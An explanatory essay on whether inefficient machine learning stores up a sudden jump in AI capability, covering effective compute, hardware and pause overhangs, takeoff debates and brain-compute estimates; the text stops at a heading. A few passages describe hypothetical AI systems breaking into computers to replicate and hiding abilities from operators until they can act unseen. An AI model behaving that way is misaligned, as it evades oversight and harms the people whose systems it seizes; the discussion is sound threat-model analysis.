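# Algorithmic overhang: does inefficient machine learning store up a sudden jump in AI capability?

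## What is an algorithmic overhang, and what would count as a sudden jump?

An algorithmic overhang is the undiscovered improvement in AI learning methods that developers could apply to existing computers as soon as they found it. Today's AI systems learn from far more text than any person could read and use far more computation than a human brain seems to need, while the world's stock of AI chips grows every year. If somebody found a much more efficient way of learning, developers could run it within weeks on hardware already in data centres. Some researchers think AI capability would then leap, while others think such improvements come too gradually and take too much experimenting to cause a leap. The answer matters to governments that hope to see dangerous systems coming and to anyone who proposes a pause in AI development.

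### Compute and efficiency

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. A computer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large amount of data. Running the model after training, called inference, produces outputs without changing the parameters. Both training and inference use compute, meaning calculation, which is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.

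Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was trained on about 10,000 graphics chips and can run on about eight. Before training, developers also have to search through possible designs for one that works. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts expects this search to take much more computation than training.

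Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses it as performance per FLOP and distinguishes it from the price of hardware, measured in FLOP per dollar. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because cleaner or better-chosen training data also reduces the compute needed. The research group Epoch AI suspects in its newsletter that data accounts for most of the measured gains in efficiency.

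Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs. A child, for instance, can learn a new word after hearing it a few times. Sample efficiency and algorithmic efficiency often improve together, but a method that goes over each example hundreds of times may need little data and still use a lot of compute.

When training methods become more efficient, developers can train a stronger model with the same compute or match an earlier model with less. The second option worries people who want to regulate AI by counting FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that any legal threshold on training compute would have to keep falling as methods improved. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, such regulation would probably stop working altogether.

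### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware and algorithms in one quantity, effective compute:

E = A × C

C is the physical compute used in a training run, measured in FLOP. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, in which A equals 1. Suppose reaching a test score took 10^25 FLOP in the base year, and a better training recipe now reaches it with 10^24. Then A is 10, and a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP today gets a result that would have needed 10^26 in the base year.

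Because the two factors multiply, so do their growth rates. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts the growth of the largest training runs at about 4-fold a year over the past decade. For efficiency, it cites estimates of 3-fold a year and, for more recent models, about 6-fold. Effective compute would then grow 12-fold a year with the lower efficiency estimate and 24-fold with the higher one. These are round numbers for illustration. Published estimates of efficiency growth alone range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window*.

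The formula has a weakness. A single value of A presumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets the issue out with a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log C + b

An innovation that raises b shifts the whole line, so the saving is the same factor at every size. An innovation that raises k makes the line steeper, so the saving grows with the size of the run. Such scale-dependent innovations do occur. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. In Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A claim that some discovery is "a thousand times more efficient"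 is therefore incomplete without the scale.

### Three things people call an overhang

Researchers use the phrase "compute overhang" in several incompatible ways, according to *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers this definition useless, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. Three of the phrase's meanings matter for the question of sudden jumps.

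**Computing overhang**, or hardware overhang, is a stock of machines that better software could use far more productively than current software does. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagine that chips keep getting cheaper for decades while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. When researchers find them, AI systems copy themselves across a glut of cheap computing power and soon outnumber humans. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software comes while suitable hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is costly to build and stays rare for a while. Some people also use "overhang" to mean that running a model costs little compared with training it, although AI Impacts thinks this usage has faded.

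**Algorithmic overhang** is the gap between the learning methods in use and better ones that somebody could realistically find. Nobody doubts that better methods exist in principle, but we can't predict next year's progress from that alone. A commenter on *Taboo compute overhang* proposes a sharper definition, the possibility that a few easy-to-find insights would let someone build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) with much less compute than the largest training runs so far. The commenter admits that this is fuzzy. Even if we knew every possible design, we still wouldn't know how long researchers would need to find the good ones. The same discussion separates insights that people might find before AGI from improvements that AGI might later make to its own software, using the compute that produced it.

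**Pause overhang** is the gap between actual and attainable capability that builds up if training stops, or stays below a ceiling, while chips keep improving. AI Impacts suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute, by asking how much bigger a run the leading companies could start tomorrow if the rules allowed it. Some people argue against pauses because they could create such a gap.

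The formula E = A × C helps distinguish these overhangs. Algorithmic overhang is unused room in A, and its sudden release would raise effective compute without anyone buying a chip. A pause overhang is mostly unused room in C, because developers own or could buy more hardware than they are allowed to use for training. Lifting the limit would let C rise quickly while A stayed the same. Computing overhang matters here because the same algorithmic discovery has a larger effect in a world with ten million idle or poorly used chips than in one with ten thousand, since the finder can use it to train a larger model and run more copies. A pause matters too, because chips would keep accumulating while researchers with no large runs to prepare might still be looking for better methods.

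### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts defines a sudden jump, which it calls a technological discontinuity, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend predicted. It measures the jump's size as the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. In its example, computer chess ratings rose fairly steadily until 2007, when they jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare across technologies. The method requires some judgement about which measure to use and how to draw the past trend.

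By this measure, if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a thousandfold gain in efficiency is worth log 1,000 ÷ log 12, or about 2.8 years of progress. If it grows 24-fold, the same gain is worth about 2.2 years. The table repeats the calculation for other gains. It also includes a stricter comparison, which leaves out hardware and shows how long efficiency improvements alone would have taken to produce each gain.

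| Gain in efficiency | Years of growth in effective compute, at 12-fold (24-fold) a year | Years of growth in efficiency alone, at 3-fold (6-fold) a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 (0.7) | 2.1 (1.3) |
| 1,000-fold | 2.8 (2.2) | 6.3 (3.9) |
| 100,000-fold | 4.6 (3.6) | 10.5 (6.4) |

Whether a discovery counts as a large jump depends on the measure. A 100,000-fold gain in efficiency equals well under ten years of progress in effective compute, but more than ten years of progress in efficiency alone if efficiency had been growing 3-fold a year. Two people may therefore describe the same event as a modest discontinuity and an enormous one. The first measure gives fewer years because effective compute grows so quickly. At 12-fold a year, it multiplies by about 60 billion in ten years. A jump of three or four years in AI could therefore be a far bigger event than one of the same length in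 a field such as bridge building.

Whether the thousandfold gain is a jump then depends on how quickly it arrives. If it arrives within a month, it is a jump, because the old trend would have raised effective compute by only about 23% in that time. If effective compute instead rises a thousandfold over three years, it grows slightly slower than the old trend, which would have delivered a 1,728-fold increase. In an intermediate case, efficiency improves a thousandfold over three years while physical compute keeps growing 4-fold a year. Effective compute then rises 64,000-fold, so about four and a half years of progress at the old rate happens in three years, without an unusually large gain in any single month.

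"Fast" and "discontinuous" therefore mean different things. Growth of 12-fold a year is very fast, but it is continuous if it has been going on for a decade. If a technology that improves by 1% a year gains 11% in one step, it has jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress at its earlier rate, though hardly anyone would notice. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, another LessWrong post, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's continuous view that there will be very powerful AI before there is incredibly powerful AI. Christiano expects years to pass between the two, but the post adds that progress could still count as continuous if the gap were shorter. A feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems is a borderline case. AI Impacts does not strictly count it as a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little quicker than the one before, but grants that a fast enough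 loop would look much like one to the people living through it.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. That is how the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, gives his formula for its speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

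Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A large algorithmic overhang would mean low recalcitrance, since useful changes would take little effort. Christiano and others later broadened "takeoff" to include the acceleration before AI reaches human level, which is one reason people arguing about takeoff speeds are sometimes discussing different decades. In Bostrom's sense, a takeoff could finish within months even if capability rose continuously, and a discontinuity could happen years before takeoff begins.

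Effective compute is an input, and nobody knows exactly how much capability a given amount of it produces. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute might bring linear growth in frontier capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between. On the straight-line relation above, multiplying compute by a thousand adds a fixed amount to capability, wherever one starts. But we can't tell from the formula whether that amount would mean a better chatbot or a system that could replace a research department.

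### The two theses

People who expect a jump start from how inefficiently current AI learns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, counting the computation a brain has used by adulthood, and it places the ultimate limit on efficiency far beyond the brain. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) adds an argument about timing, which Sandberg summarised in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will need the biggest computer its makers can afford, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If missing ideas are what hold AI back, hardware will keep accumulating until someone finds them, and there will then be enough to run many copies of the system at once,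 or faster and bigger versions. On this view, a better learning method, whether found by people or by AI systems doing research, could raise capability by years' worth of progress before anyone outside the laboratory had time to respond.

The case against a jump starts with past algorithmic gains, which Genewein and colleagues attribute largely to many incremental changes that add up, and only in small part to breakthroughs like the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that if the important innovations pay off only at large scale, a shortage of compute makes them harder to discover as well as to use, because finding them would take very large experiments. AI Impacts argues that easy copying does not create a jump by itself, because a new program normally replaces a slightly worse one that already runs on the same machines. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* doubts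 that easy improvements would still be available when AI reaches human level, given how hard developers look for them. On this view, better methods keep arriving gradually, and weaker versions of a dangerous ability appear publicly in products and test results before the dangerous version exists.

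## How could stored-up inefficiency turn into a sudden jump?

Between 2010 and 2014, several years before large language models existed, researchers worked out the argument for a jump. They imagined that programmers might need decades to write software as capable as a person, and asked what would happen if the hardware was ready long before the software.

### The software-limited argument

Shulman and Sandberg began with a forecast by several prominent AI researchers that hardware would keep improving exponentially, making processing power beyond that of a human brain cheap within a few decades. Programmers would then probably need at most two more decades to write software with broadly human abilities, and human-level AI would exist before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer*, the forecast also has human-level AI leading to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly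 produce much more capable ones.

Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because owning a fast computer doesn't tell anyone how to program intelligence. Shulman and Sandberg found some support for this objection. Better hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but in many fields the link was weak, and better software often brought bigger gains. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence hadn't improved as radically. They suspected a serial bottleneck. AI might depend on a series of rare inventions and on experiments that researchers have to finish before they can move on, in which case 10,000 people working for one year couldn't do what 1,000 people do in ten.

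If that is right, human-level AI comes later than the forecast, but it also comes more suddenly. The argument has five steps:

1. Chips keep getting cheaper, whether or not AI software makes any progress.
2. The ideas needed for human-level AI come late, when affordable hardware is already more than powerful enough to run it.
3. Once the software works, its owners can use the spare hardware at once, for more copies or for faster or bigger versions.
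4. The AI's "effective intelligence" grows in proportion to the hardware it runs on.
5. More effective intelligence makes the intelligence explosion bigger and faster.

Step 2 assumes that extra hardware can't make up for missing ideas. If it could, somebody would build a human-level system with inefficient software as soon as a big enough computer became affordable, and there would be little hardware to spare. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* similarly argues that if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, it would be surprising for an AI project not to be using a lot of it already. Events since 2010 mostly support the commenter. Developers of language models have found that more compute makes their systems better, and they have kept enlarging their biggest training runs. The assumption could still hold for an undiscovered idea that no amount of compute can replace.

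Salamon and Bostrom explain in *The Intelligence Explosion* that spare hardware would be useful immediately because, once research has produced the first AI, making another only requires copying the software. Owners could keep buying computing power and starting new copies until an extra copy earned less than it cost to run. They could also move the program to faster machines, which nobody can do with a human brain.

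### Stronger systems or more copies

A better algorithm lets developers get more capability from existing chips, either by training a stronger system or by running more or faster copies of one they already know how to build. The 2010 argument is mainly about running copies, while people who worry about inefficient learning today are often thinking about training.

If a new method needed a thousandth of the compute at every scale, developers could use the same chips for the same number of weeks and train a system that would previously have needed a thousand times as much compute. This only works if the method keeps improving as they scale it up. If it levels off after matching today's best system, developers could get existing abilities with less compute, but they wouldn't get a stronger system. They would also have to wait for the new training run to finish.

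Developers can run many copies of a trained model without further training. On the rough guess that GPT-4 took 10,000 chips to train and takes eight to run, the training cluster could run 1,250 copies on the day training ended. However, developers can do this with every new model, including models that involve no algorithmic discovery. The copies cause a jump only if they can do something important that copies of the previous model couldn't.

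A discovery may reduce the compute needed to train a model or to run it, without reducing both. If a method learns from fewer examples but produces a model of the usual size, training takes less compute but running each copy takes as much as before. Shrinking a finished model reduces only the compute needed to run it.

An owner with 32 times as much hardware as one copy needs could run 32 copies. If the program divides well across many processors, the owner could instead run one copy up to 32 times as fast, completing a year's thinking in about 11 days. The choice matters because of the serial bottleneck. If 10,000 human researchers can't do ten years of work in one year, then 10,000 copies of an artificial researcher probably can't either. Faster thinking helps more, but the copies would still have to wait for experiments that take a fixed amount of time. So the bottleneck that makes human-level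 AI arrive late, with hardware to spare, also limits how much the AI could use that hardware to advance research. The spare hardware would be more useful for work that divides easily, such as writing ordinary software or running a business.

### Early and late arrivals

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the arrival of human-level AI would be gentler if it came early. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and a human-level program always needs the same amount of computing power. In one world, programmers finish the software in year 0, when a fixed budget pays for one copy, and in another they finish it in year 10.

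| Year | Copies the budget can run if the software arrives in year 0 | Copies the budget can run if the software arrives in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 |
| 12 | 64 | 64 |

Over ten years, five doublings turn one copy into 32. From year 10 onwards, both worlds have the same number of copies. But in the early world the number grew by about 41% a year, so people had a decade to get used to AI workers while they were scarce. In the late world the number goes from zero to 32 overnight. A twenty-year delay would raise the starting number to 1,024. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, the rate that Bostrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence*, even a ten-year delay would raise it to about 100.

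Sandberg therefore thought it was hard to make a coherent case that the AI transition would be both late and smooth. He thought a late, sharp transition would be dangerous because it would leave little time to make the AI systems safe and would reward whoever moved first. He considered the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law but doubted anyone would want to.

The example leaves out the market for chips. Other people are already using the spare hardware in year 10 for other things. As Bostrom points out, investors would bid up the price of computing until running one more copy cost about as much as the copy earned. The first buyers would get 32 copies for their money, and later buyers would get fewer. A project that had the technology to itself might keep the price lower, because nobody else would be bidding for chips to run the same software.

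### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom generalised the argument with a formula for the speed of takeoff, in which the growth of intelligence equals optimisation power (effort) divided by recalcitrance (difficulty). If effort stays the same and recalcitrance falls to a tenth, the system improves ten times as fast. Bostrom calls the formula only qualitative, since nobody has said how to measure any of the three quantities. It is mainly useful for separating when a takeoff might start from how fast it would go, which people often confuse. The start depends on how hard it is to reach human level, while the speed depends on how hard it is to get from there to far beyond human level, and this second step could be much easier.

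The easiest improvements usually come first, so recalcitrance normally rises as a project goes on, but it can also fall. In a jigsaw puzzle, the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because there are few places left to put them. Bostrom looks for similar falls near human level in three things developers can improve: algorithms, content (what the system knows) and hardware.

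Bostrom considers a hardware overhang likely because he expects hardware to be fairly easy to add. Somebody whose program runs on a personal computer could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, and custom chips might add another factor of 10 to 100. He is less sure about what he calls algorithm overhang, meaning improvements that people have already designed and that become usable once the system reaches human level. This is narrower than algorithmic overhang in the sense of better methods that somebody could still find. Bostrom also admits that the first human-level system might come from a large project on expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply. Today's leading AI developers look much more like such a project than like a programmer with a personal computer.

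His example of a content overhang is easier to check against what happened. He imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a machine. Because it knows so little, its overall ability is only about human level. Then it reads the whole Library of Congress within a few weeks and becomes at least weakly superintelligent. When the *Superintelligence 6* reading group discussed the chapter, a commenter asked why such a system wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. Language models developed this way. They learned to understand text by being trained on enormous amounts of it from the start. By the time a model could read as well as a ten-year-old, developers had already used up much of the text that was supposed to cause the jump.

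Bostrom also expects optimisation power to grow, first because a promising system would attract money and researchers, and later because the system would work on improving itself. Takeoff could then be fast even if recalcitrance stays constant. He concludes that a takeoff lasting minutes to a few years looks more likely than one lasting decades, but he doesn't rule out the slower one.

### The system that comes just before

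The fast reader example illustrates a general problem. Suppose an AI system becomes extremely capable by using a large stock of spare hardware. A slightly worse system, with a somewhat worse algorithm or less training data, probably existed a little earlier, and its owners could have used the same hardware. That system would already have been nearly as capable, and the system before it would have been nearly as capable as that one.

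The formula for effective compute, E = A × C, makes the objection exact. Let A₁ be the algorithmic efficiency of the earlier system and A₂ that of the later one. If both use the same stock of compute C, then

E₂ ÷ E₁ = (A₂ × C) ÷ (A₁ × C) = A₂ ÷ A₁

More hardware makes both systems more powerful by the same proportion, so C cancels out. If algorithms improve by 10% at a time, effective compute also rises by 10% at a time, whether the world has ten thousand chips or ten million.

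One reply is that some ideas may not come in slightly worse versions. If software needs one conceptual insight to make good use of the hardware, then systems get little out of the spare chips until someone has that insight, and every system built with it can use them all. There is no system in between, so A₂ is far larger than A₁.

This reply is logically sound, but it changes what the argument rests on. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* suggests that the correct algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does, then points out that the overhang can't explain this discontinuity, so we need another explanation. A jump therefore requires both a large store of hardware or undiscovered efficiency and a threshold, meaning an improvement that does little until it is complete.

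### Christiano's case for continuity

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* gives general reasons to expect no such threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, answers the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

Christiano proposes a test based on world output, which he expects to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than today. In the sudden scenario that he rejects, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. His "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards, but AI starts to change the world earlier, before anyone has a superintelligent system.

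His basic argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse AI will probably exist before an incredibly intelligent one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the economy and military power almost as much. The first premise relies on competition. A slightly worse version of a valuable product is usually easier to make, so if it is nearly as useful and many people are trying to make the product, somebody will probably sell the worse version first. By the same reasoning, if a mediocre algorithm could earn money on spare hardware, somebody would already be running it there.

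Yudkowsky mostly disputes the second premise. He agrees that there will be some precursor, but he denies that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights has 95% of the ability, or that 95% of the ability has anything like 95% of the effect. He says that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. He also thinks world output is a poor place to look for early signs. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so a system that designed one in an hour would hardly change anything. He thinks output could stay on its old trend until an AI was capable enough to get around such obstacles.

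These examples show that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow from the existence of precursors alone, but they don't establish how often precursors turn out to be nearly useless. Yudkowsky himself says he is describing possibilities nobody has ruled out. He also grants that gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train today's models, leads to somewhat smoother progress than evolution did. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

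Even if Christiano is right that the change will be continuous, it could be hard to keep up with. The researcher Tom Davidson has modelled a continuous takeoff. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports his estimate that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

### What could create a threshold

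The simplest possible cause is a single missing insight. Bostrom suggests that if programmers take long enough to find one key idea, everything else will be ready when they do, and the AI might jump straight from below human level to far above it. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* replies that this seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that one could make the same argument about any unfinished project. Making the idea plausible for AI in particular requires some evidence that intelligence is unusual.

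The best-known evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that evolution can't have added very many genes to get from an ape like a chimpanzee to a human, yet humans can build nuclear plants and chimpanzees can't do even a tenth of the job, so small changes to a design must sometimes bring ability in many fields at once. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. A quality that isn't being selected for can change abruptly, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly and would pick up the intermediate gains. Both points seem right to some extent. The human case suggests that small design changes can have such broad effects, but it is weak evidence about whether engineers who test every partial improvement would come across such a change suddenly.

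A threshold can also come from tasks in which every step has to work. Suppose a mistake in any step of a 100-step project ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 3 projects in 100,000. At 99% it completes 37% of them, and at 99.9% about 90%. A modest improvement in reliability takes the system from useless to valuable on these projects. However, the system that is 90% reliable can already complete about 35% of ten-step projects, so its developers would have something to sell well before the long projects became possible. A sudden jump would require reliability to improve a lot at once, or the shorter projects to be worthless.

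Spare hardware matters more when one method overtakes another. Bostrom describes an AI with two parts, one that uses specialised techniques and one that reasons generally, and the system always uses the better of their two answers. Suppose the specialised part scores 50, and the general part starts at 0 and gains 10 points a month. The system's score stays at 50 for five months, then rises by 10 points a month, although nobody is working any harder. The system's rate of improvement changes suddenly, but its score doesn't jump, because the general part was improving all along.

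But suppose that the two methods are rivals in the wider industry, and that the newer one runs on only a thousandth of the hardware because the older one still gives better results. Once the new method matches the old one with far less hardware, developers have a strong reason to move their chips over to it. The compute behind the new method could then grow a thousandfold in the time it takes to prepare a few large training runs. At the usual 4-fold a year, that growth would have taken about five years. C no longer cancels out, because the earlier and later systems use very different amounts of it. The most likely cause of such a switch would be a new kind of learner, built on different principles from language models. The switch would be less abrupt if investors noticed the new method's progress and moved some of their chips early, or if developers scaled it up tenfold at a time and stopped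 to test each version.

Other thresholds lie in the world outside the AI system. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, a single neutron starts a chain with a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

neutrons as long as k is below 1. That comes to 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Above 1 the chain keeps growing until something stops it. The builders added material gradually, and the pile was almost critical an hour before it was critical, but the two states behave completely differently.

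AI systems that acquire their own computing power could have a similar threshold. Suppose each copy, before somebody shuts it down, earns enough money or breaks into enough computers to start k new copies. Every outbreak dies out while k is below 1, but once k passes 1, the copies multiply until they run out of machines they can reach. The world's stock of chips then determines how far the outbreak goes. AI systems that improve AI research could cross a similar threshold if each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size.

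People watching a nuclear pile can see k approaching 1, because the neutron count climbs steeply beforehand. An AI system with reasons to hide its abilities might give less warning. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to conceal 95% of what its actions mean would take no forbidden action, since it would expect its operators to catch it. It would act only once it was very sure it could conceal everything. Its skill at concealment could improve quite smoothly while its operators saw only good behaviour until it acted.

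## How large are the inefficiency and the stock of compute?

A sudden jump in AI capability would need a much better learning method and a lot of hardware to run it on. Researchers can't measure a method that hasn't been found, so they compare today's models with the human brain, the only learner known to reach human level. The hardware is easier to count, although its owners publish few details.

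### What people and models learn from

A person who heard and read 30,000 words a day until the age of 20 would take in 219 million words. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, the person's total is about 285 million tokens. The figures Cannell (2023) suggests in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* put GPT-4's training data at roughly 10 trillion tokens, about 35,000 times as much.

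Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience, gets a much smaller ratio because he counts thoughts. He estimates that a brain thinks at about 10 tokens a second, or 10 billion tokens in 30 years, so GPT-4's data would equal about 1,000 lifetimes. A child also learns by seeing and touching things, and nobody has a good way to convert that into tokens. These figures are rough, but models clearly need far more text than people do.

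### The computation in a human lifetime

A method that needed little data but as much computation as before wouldn't free any chips. The gap in computation therefore matters more for an overhang than the gap in data.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain. He added up the activity of neurons and their connections, scaled up from software that can replace a small part such as the retina, worked out how much computation the brain's energy supply allows, and looked at how much its parts communicate. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he worked for, Carlsmith says 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough. The uncertainty is very large, and the count of neural activity alone gives a range of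 10^13 to 10^17.

Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so the central estimate for a lifetime is

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The largest training run of known size is Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that the run, which xAI carried out for the model's 2025 release, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the central estimate for a human lifetime.

| Assumed speed of a brain (FLOP per second) | Computation in 30 years (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compute, in human lifetimes |
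|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |

Bigger runs may well exist. Companies rarely publish how much compute their training runs use, and Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

A ratio of 500 doesn't mean Grok 4 learned 500 times less efficiently than a person, because Grok 4 and a 30-year-old human don't have the same abilities. If xAI had trained the model for ten times as long with the same learning method, the ratio would have risen to 5,000.

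### Where the figure of 100,000 comes from

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, estimates that language models learn roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. The comparison, explained in a footnote, tries to hold performance constant. For the human, they use the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimate of 10^24 FLOP. For the AI, they use a future model they call GPT-6, and assume its developers will train it with about 10^29 FLOP if training runs keep growing at their historical rate. If that model turned out to be as capable as a human, it would have needed 100,000 times as much compute.

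The two ratios use the same figure for the brain but different figures for the AI. The imagined model takes 200 times as much compute as Grok 4, which raises the ratio from 500 to 100,000. Nobody has measured that factor of 200. The gap would be 1,000-fold if present methods could produce a human-level system with 10^27 FLOP, and 10-million-fold if they needed 10^31. The current web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more cautious than the original and applies the figure only to "some ways of measuring".

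OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the computation in a human lifetime on the central estimate. It could write fluent paragraphs but was far less capable than an adult at most things. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes, and Cannell thought it still lacked much of a human expert's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. By this rough comparison, language models seem to need more compute than people to reach adult ability. But if a brain performs 10^17 FLOP a second, GPT-4 used only a fifth of a lifetime's computation, and its weaknesses are much weaker evidence about how efficiently it learned.

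### What the comparison leaves out

Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and one could count this as training that a language model has to do from scratch. But the genome limits how much evolution could pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Genes can encode a way of learning and a rough wiring plan, but they have no room for most of what an adult knows.

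The figure for Grok 4 also leaves out a search, namely the many experiments developers run before they settle on a design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for such experiments rather than for final training runs. The search doesn't need to be repeated once a good design is found. So evolution's long head start is a reason to think a brain-like method would be hard to discover, but it doesn't increase the compute needed to use the method afterwards.

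GPT-4 also knows far more facts than any one person, as Cannell points out, and some of its extra training went into learning them. People would be the less efficient learners if the task were to know a little about every subject on the internet. This objection to calling models inefficient is weaker for the abilities that matter most to a jump, such as doing original research, where broad knowledge doesn't fully make up for weak reasoning.

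Part of the data gap may come from developers' choice of model size. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by its number of training tokens. With about the same compute, a developer can train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of data or a model a hundredth of that size on a hundred lifetimes. The smaller model costs less to run, so developers have good reason to prefer it. People can't make this trade because they don't live long enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the best balance of size and data for AI models also applied to brains, a brain would need about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides. Brains may therefore need less data partly because they are bigger, and their learning rule may not be thousands of times better.

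Cannell's most serious objection to the overhang argument is that FLOP may be the wrong measure, because a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Cannell estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in 30 years and moves about as many bytes. AI chips can perform 100 to 1,000 operations in the time they take to fetch one byte, so a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP might move only 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 bytes. That is within the brain's range, and the gap between the training run and the brain more or less disappears when measured in bytes moved.

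Chips compensate for slow memory by fetching a number once and using it on many training examples at the same time. A method that learned from one experience at a time, as people do, couldn't do this as easily. It might need very few FLOP and still run slowly on the chips that companies already own.

Cannell believes that brains are close to the limits of efficient hardware and that their learning method leaves little room for a dramatic improvement in software. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree about the software, arguing that AI can use methods that brains can't, such as weight sharing, in which a network uses the same learned connections in many places at once. Even if Cannell is right, efficiency doesn't limit size. A commenter on his essay replies that a superintelligence could use a brain as big as a factory.

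### Room to improve

On the central estimate, the brain is evidence that about 10^24 FLOP is enough to turn a newborn into a capable adult. This is useful mainly as evidence against the claim that learning methods are already near their limit. It doesn't show that anyone is about to work out how to match that efficiency. Brains were just as efficient in 1960 and 2000, and knowing this wouldn't have helped anyone predict which ideas AI researchers would find next or when.

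A large gap does not imply that developers will close it in one step. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, ordinary progress would close a 500-fold gap in 5.7 years.

Progress could also stop well before the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI systems improving their own software might run into diminishing returns at any stage. A 100,000-fold gain is about 17 doublings. If, as they suggest for illustration, progress is equally likely to stop after any number of doublings up to the limit, the average is a little over eight doublings, or a gain of about 300-fold. That would still be a very large improvement, but more than 300 times smaller than the 100,000-fold limit.

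### The installed stock

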